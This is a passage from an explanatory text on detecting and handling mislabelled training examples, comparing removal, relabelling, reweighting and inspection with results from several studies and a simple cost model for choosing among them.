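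Instability does not explain these results. When the researchers trained the question-answering model twice, with different starting parameters, data order and batch size, 78% to 88% of the examples in the top tenth by self-influence stayed the same, depending on the layers and method. For a translation model the overlap was 41% to 65%, compared with 10% expected by chance. Self-influence therefore seems much more stable than influence on other examples, for which Bejan and colleagues cite a maximum overlap of 33% from earlier work. A larger version of the question-answering model shared only 42% to 68% of its top tenth with the original, so a ranking from one model may not suit another.

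### Removing the flagged examples

Bejan and colleagues also removed the examples with the highest self-influence and retrained. They tested each model on data like its training data or on data from another source:

| Training data | Test data | Share kept | Score with all the data | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 90% | 59.1 | 58.5 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 98% | 78.1 | 77.5 |
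| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 90% | 78.1 | 74.6 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 95% | 16.1 | 19.0 |
| Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia comments | 95% | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| Wikipedia comments | Comments from news sites | 90% | 95.3 | 95.4 |
| Paracrawl translations | News translations | 10% | 21.4 | 30.5 |

Question answering is scored by the percentage of answers that match exactly, toxic comment detection by accuracy, and translation by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

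Removal helped most by far on Paracrawl, a collection of 100 million sentence pairs from the web. Most of the pairs are unusable, so deleting 90% of them improved results. Removal hurt results on the two question sets when the test data came from the same source as the training data. The figures somewhat overstate the benefit of removal, because they come from the best of several choices of layers, and the table has no comparison with random removal.

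The gain in transfer from Natural Questions to TriviaQA probably did not come from removing wrong labels, since the experts who checked the examples found those lower in the ranking. Self-influence can apparently identify examples that are unhelpful for a new task even when it does not identify mislabelled ones.

Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, tested removal on CheXpert and METER-ML, two datasets with natural label errors. CheXpert contains chest X-rays that software labelled from doctors' reports, and METER-ML contains aerial and satellite images of sites that emit methane. They chose a detector that trains a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network and then applies confident learning. Experts had checked the labels of the validation and test images.

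Removal helped most with about 4,000 to 20,000 training examples, and made little difference with more. With 5% of CheXpert, removal raised AUROC by 3.3 points for an enlarged heart but lowered it by 0.5 for fluid in the lungs. For another condition, consolidation, removal reduced performance when the researchers used at least a quarter of the data. They suggest that some of the removed labels were correct or otherwise informative.

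Each X-ray in CheXpert has labels for 14 findings. Discarding the whole image when its labels looked unreliable worked poorly, while discarding only the suspect labels worked better. The best results came from using the clean validation labels to choose separately for each class how much to remove.

TracIn did well in the same paper's detection tests. On the human errors in CIFAR-10N, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.914, against 0.866 for the chosen detector. The researchers used clean validation labels to stop training early, before the network could fit most of the errors. They took TracIn's cut-off from confident learning, and TracIn did much worse with other cut-offs.

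Removal helps little when there are few errors to find. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) studied 870,514 apps. Three detectors agreed in flagging 7,598 of them, less than 1%. Neither deleting the flagged apps nor reversing their labels improved the model. Larger deletions did more harm, which the paper attributes to the loss of useful cases.

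Removing flagged examples works much better when errors are common and the flags are precise. Li and colleagues retrained networks without the examples that their label-swap method had flagged. Test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples did not help. When the labels are clean, the method flags few examples, so removing them can do little damage.

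The measured benefit of cleaning training data also depends on the test labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of scanned documents and corrected the labels of 1,166 test pages. A LayoutLMv3 document model trained on the original labels predicted the original wrong label for 76% of those pages and the corrected one for 16%. The original test labels therefore counted repeated training errors as correct, which can hide the benefit of cleaning.

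### Relabelling and reweighting

Correcting a label keeps the example in the training set. In the RVL-CDIP audit, retraining on corrected labels raised every model's accuracy by 2.2 to 2.8 points, on top of the effect of fixing the test set.

Automatic relabelling is less reliable than careful correction. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) tested two methods on news articles with 40% of the labels wrong. Its method, Relabeler, repaired 90% of the wrong labels it detected, and a competing method repaired 57%. Pickler and colleagues assume in their benchmark that every detected error gets its true label, but acknowledge that relabelling in practice can introduce new errors.

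Replacing suspect labels with the model's predictions is particularly risky for rare examples, because it will tend to give the hairless dog the label of whatever common animal it resembles. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) reports that existing correction methods are less accurate for rare classes and can add noise to them. Deleting a rare correct example loses useful information, and relabelling it wrongly also teaches the model something false.

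Reweighting changes how much each example counts in training. Bejan and colleagues sorted the data into 10 or 25 groups by self-influence and let an algorithm choose which group to train on at each step, according to how much the model had recently learned from each. The scores below are on test data like the training data, except for Paracrawl:

| Data | All data | Removal | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
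| Paracrawl (BLEU) | 21.4 | 30.5 | 31.4 |
| Natural Questions (exact match) | 59.1 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| Wikipedia comments (accuracy) | 91.7 | 91.8 | 93.6 |

The comment classifier here is a different model from the one in the earlier table. Reweighting did better than removal on all three datasets, though on Natural Questions it was only slightly better than using all the data. On Paracrawl, the algorithm soon stopped using the 92% of sentence pairs with the highest self-influence, which is nearly what the best fixed cut-off removed. On the Wikipedia comments, it continued throughout training to use the group with the highest self-influence, which a fixed cut-off would have removed.

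The method takes more compute than removal because it needs scores from one trained model and then a second training run. It also takes time to learn which groups are useful, and removal still performed better after 10,000 steps on Paracrawl.

### Choosing an action from the mix

Suppose a share *m* of the flagged examples have wrong labels and the rest are rare but correct. Removing a wrong label improves the model by *b* on average, and removing a rare correct example harms it by *c*. If these effects simply add up, removal pays when *mb* is greater than (1 − *m*)*c*, which means

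*m* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

If removing a rare correct example does twice as much harm as removing a mislabelled one does good, removing all the flagged examples helps overall only if more than two-thirds of them are mislabelled.

The table applies this to 1,000 flagged examples, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 2. Automatic relabelling repairs 90% of the wrong labels, but also changes 30% of the correct ones. Each of those changes counts as a loss of 3, because the model loses a useful example and gains a wrong label. Repairing a wrong label counts as a gain of 1, the same as removing it, assuming the data already contain plenty of similar correct examples.

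| Wrong labels among the 1,000 | Remove all | Halve their weight | Relabel automatically | Inspect and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | +700 | +350 | +720 | +900 |
| 500 | −500 | −250 | 0 | +500 |
| 200 | −1,400 | −700 | −540 | +200 |

Inspection gives the best result in every row if the inspector makes no mistakes, but the table doesn't account for the inspector's time. Each row takes 1,000 checks, and inspection in the last row yields less than a quarter of the benefit it does in the first. If the time for one check is worth at least 0.3 units of improvement, inspection is not worthwhile in the last row, and leaving the data alone is best.

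Halving every weight is a compromise between keeping and removing. Under these simple assumptions it is never better than both, so reweighting can outperform them only by treating groups differently or changing the weights during training, as Bejan and colleagues' algorithm did. Inspection also allows wrong labels to be corrected and, as D'souza and colleagues suggest, atypical examples to be given more weight.

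Checking 100 randomly chosen flagged examples is enough to estimate the share *m* with a standard error of at most five percentage points. The values of *b* and *c* are harder to estimate, but retraining with and without the flagged examples shows their combined effect, as long as the test set has reliable labels and includes rare cases.

A detector can be accurate overall even when most of its flags on rare subtypes are wrong. Suppose it flags 900 examples from common subtypes, 810 of them mislabelled, and 100 from rare subtypes, 20 of them mislabelled. Overall, 83% of the flags are right, well above the two-thirds needed for removal to help. Removing all 1,000 examples improves the model by 490 units, but removing only the 900 common ones improves it by 630, because removing the rare ones gains 20 units and loses 160.
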